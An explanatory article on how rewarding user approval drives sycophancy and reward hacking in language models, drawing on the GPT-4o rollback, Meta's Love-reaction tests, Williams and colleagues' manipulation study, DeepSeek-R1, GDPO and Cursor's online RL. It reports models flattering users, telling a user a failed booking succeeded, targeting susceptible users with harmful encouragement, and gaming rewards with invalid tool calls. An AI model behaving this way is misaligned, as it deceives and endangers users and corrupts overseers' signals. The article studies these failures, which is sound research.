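The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change was "an additional reward signal" based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, so it probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy,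 and memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI called this an early assessment.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version and the company compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to check this. The company released the model based on the users' reactions and later described this as "the wrong call". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for The New York Times, report that people in the A/B test were also more likely to return to this version daily. Before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy.

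The A/B test was a poor safeguard because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal the update had added to the reward. A model trained to earn more approval should do well on such a test even if its replies are no better. The testers' doubts were the only evidence against the release that didn't depend on users' approval.

The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. This may not have solved the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version dated from late March and was one of the last couple of updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic.

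OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. In the longer account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, give hands-on testing more influence, and block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI did not disclose how it converted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into reward, how much weight they had, or how the model behaved with only that signal removed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer diagnosis from inside the company, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. That may be right, but outsiders can't check it without a version of the model that differs only in that weight. Some sycophancy may also come from earlier training. *Locating Sycophancy Across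 Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of it in models trained only to predict text, though another researcher did not find the same in OpenAI's models of that kind.

### When flattery earns more than a correct answer

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. A correct but blunt reply scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.3 on approval. A wrong but flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weight β on approval, the flattering reply wins when

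0.6 + 0.9β > 1.0 + 0.3β

which means β > 2/3.

| Reply | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.5, primary reward cut to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and blunt | 1.15 | 1.24 | 0.85 |
| Wrong and flattering | 1.05 | 1.32 | 0.87 |

The last column fits OpenAI's explanation. The weight on approval stays at 0.5, which was safe before, but other changes weaken the primary reward, so the flattering reply gets the higher total reward. A developer who tests each change alone could miss this.

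The threshold also depends on how well the primary reward detects the error. A reward model might give a fluent wrong answer 0.6. If an automatic check gave it 0 instead, the flattering reply would score higher only when β was above about 1.67. Rewarding approval is therefore more dangerous for personal advice, where replies can't be checked this way, than for arithmetic.

### Three weights on Love reactions

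Han and colleagues tested different weights for user approval with users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. Users can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply, but do so for only about one reply in 1,000. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a Love reaction. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, all with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and compared them in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

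| Weight on approval | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 1,280 Love reactions per million replies instead of 1,000. Han and colleagues summarize the result as up to 28% more Love reactions "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with the 28% increase scored 16% lower on helpfulness. The safety score also fell, by similar amounts at both weights.

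The chatbots became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight on user approval sometimes said goodbye in every reply, even when the user had given no sign of leaving. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot had learned to say goodbye without having the pleasant conversation first.

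The approval model had seemed reliable before training because its average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions across ten earlier chatbots. But none of those chatbots had been trained on its predictions, and a proxy can stop working once an agent optimizes it, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments.

The training method may have made the goodbyes more likely. Each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts, so a needless goodbye on an approval prompt lost no points for being unhelpful. The researchers suggest rewarding approval only when the helpfulness score is also high, but they did not test this.

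The evidence for the 28% increase is strong. The 9.7% increase is less certain, because its confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7% and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many.

### Learning which users to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) made approval the only reward. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on feedback from other language models playing the users. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted encouragement. In another task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool's output, so the model learned to tell them that the booking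 had succeeded.

The researchers then made only some of the simulated users susceptible, meaning that they approved of harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

A developer who looks at average approval can miss this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the two replies keep their primary rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, and β is 0.5.

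| Users | Approval of blunt reply | Approval of flattering reply | Total for blunt reply | Total for flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most (98%) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.85 |
| Susceptible (2%) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.10 |

A model that can tell the two groups apart gets the most approval by flattering only the 2%, even though approval seems to favor honesty on average, at 0.59 for the blunt reply and 0.51 for the flattering one.

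Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some tasks. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after the harmful training, and never changed when only 2% of users were susceptible.

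These experiments show that a model can learn to target a small group, but they don't measure how often real users would reward it for doing so. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users approve of harmful replies, and acknowledge that some set-ups are unrealistic. The models also had no primary reward to discourage harmful replies, apart from the safety examples in one of the remedies.

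*Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provides some evidence from real users. The researchers searched conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. For example, the potential to seriously distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these three effects got more thumbs-up than average.

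The primary reward may not reliably prevent this. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes preferred the reply with more potential for harm. Users' later opinions may not help much either, because most users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them went on believing them. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude did regret it, so measuring long-term satisfaction could reveal some mistakes that an immediate thumbs-up would not.

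Reducing flattery can also lower user approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o, and that some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. A developer who judged the change by approval would have considered it a failure.

### Adding preference reward late

Developers can also limit the harm by training on approval for less time. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason. The second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference reward only in the last 400. Before that, the model learned mainly from rewards computed by fixed rules, such as checking whether a maths answer was correct.

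DeepSeek found that more steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. In one training run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. The company did not report comparing different lengths, so 400 steps worked but may not be the best number. The helpfulness preferences came from another DeepSeek model that judged pairs of replies, not from users.

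Knox and Stone could phase out their human reward because it was only guidance. DeepSeek's preference reward covered general requests that have no checkable answer, so it was part of the goal and had to remain. DeepSeek introduced this reward late in training, which gave the model less time to exploit it.

DeepSeek also rewarded the model for reasoning in one language instead of mixing several. In a test on a smaller model, this slightly lowered programming performance and left maths performance about the same. The company kept the reward because people find reasoning in one language easier to read.

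Removing a reward doesn't necessarily undo its effects. In 2026, OpenAI investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. The cause was a style reward used to train a "Nerdy" personality, not user approval. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, this reward scored replies with creature words above otherwise similar ones. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* adds that the personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and that a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and goblin mentions became more common again.

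### What normalization does to the weight

Even a carefully chosen weight may not have the effect a developer expects. DeepSeek-R1's training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of replies to each prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The model then becomes more likely to give replies with positive advantages. When developers use several rewards, they usually add them up before normalizing the total.

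Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this discards information. Suppose a reply can earn one point for correctness and one for format, and the model writes two replies. If their totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. They are the same if the totals are 0 and 2, even though the better reply then meets both goals.

The same thing happens to the blunt and flattering replies. With β at 0, the blunt reply's reward is 0.4 higher, and its advantage is +0.71. With β at 0.7, the flattering reply's reward is 0.02 higher, and its advantage is also +0.71. A tiny change in β across 2/3 therefore reverses the training signal without weakening it. Larger groups soften this effect, but dividing by the standard deviation still removes the overall scale of the reward differences.

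The weight can even have no effect. If every reply in a group is correct and earns the same primary reward, their total rewards differ only in the approval term, which is scaled by β. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then cancels β, so a weight of 0.01 pushes the model toward the best-liked reply as strongly as a weight of 1. As a model improves and more of its groups are entirely correct, approval could gain influence without anyone changing its weight. *Decomposer* (2026) describes the more general problem that a reward that varies a lot between replies can dominate the total, whatever weights the developer chose.

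GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) normalizes each reward separately within the group, then takes their weighted sum. Finally, it rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts. In the all-correct group, the primary reward contributes nothing and approval contributes in proportion to β, so a small β gives this group small advantages compared with other groups in the batch.

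Separate normalization also changes the effect of a given weight, so a developer who switches methods has to choose the weights again. For the blunt and flattering replies, the advantages are +0.71 and −0.71 on the primary reward, and the reverse on approval. The blunt reply now scores higher overall as long as β is below 1, instead of 2/3. That threshold would still be 1 if the replies' approval differed by only 0.01, because normalization enlarges small differences too.

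In tests on using software tools, a small model trained with GDPO had an average accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of its replies correctly, compared with 76.3%. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary GRPO, but the model never learned the required format.

Neither method made the weights fully reliable. In maths training, the researchers gave one reward for correct answers and another for replies under a length limit, which is much easier to earn. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. Rewarding a short reply only if it was also correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised a model's accuracy on a hard maths competition from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of replies over the limit rose from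 0.2% to 12.3%.

None of these tests used approval from people, but the conditional reward resembles the remedy that Han and colleagues proposed. If approval counted only for replies with a primary reward of at least 0.8, the flattering reply would earn 0.6 and the blunt one at least 1.0, whatever the weight on approval. But approval could then no longer correct the primary reward. If the reward model wrongly gave a good reply 0.5, users' approval would not raise its reward.

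### Products that learn from live reactions

Some companies now train models on what users do as well as on what they like. Cursor is a code editor with a feature called Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

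0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor also trains Composer, an agent for longer programming tasks, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe an A/B test in which 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in users' code and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

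Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. The training system discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Tab was meant to earn zero for doing nothing, but the same rule would have led Composer to make fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the drop and changed the reward.

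Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking riskier but also easier to catch, because real users are trying to get something done and will notice when the agent fails. This is plausible for code, which a programmer has to run and will replace if it doesn't work. It is less plausible for a chatbot that tells people their suspicions are correct, since the users in Sharma and colleagues' study who adopted false beliefs mostly didn't notice anything wrong.
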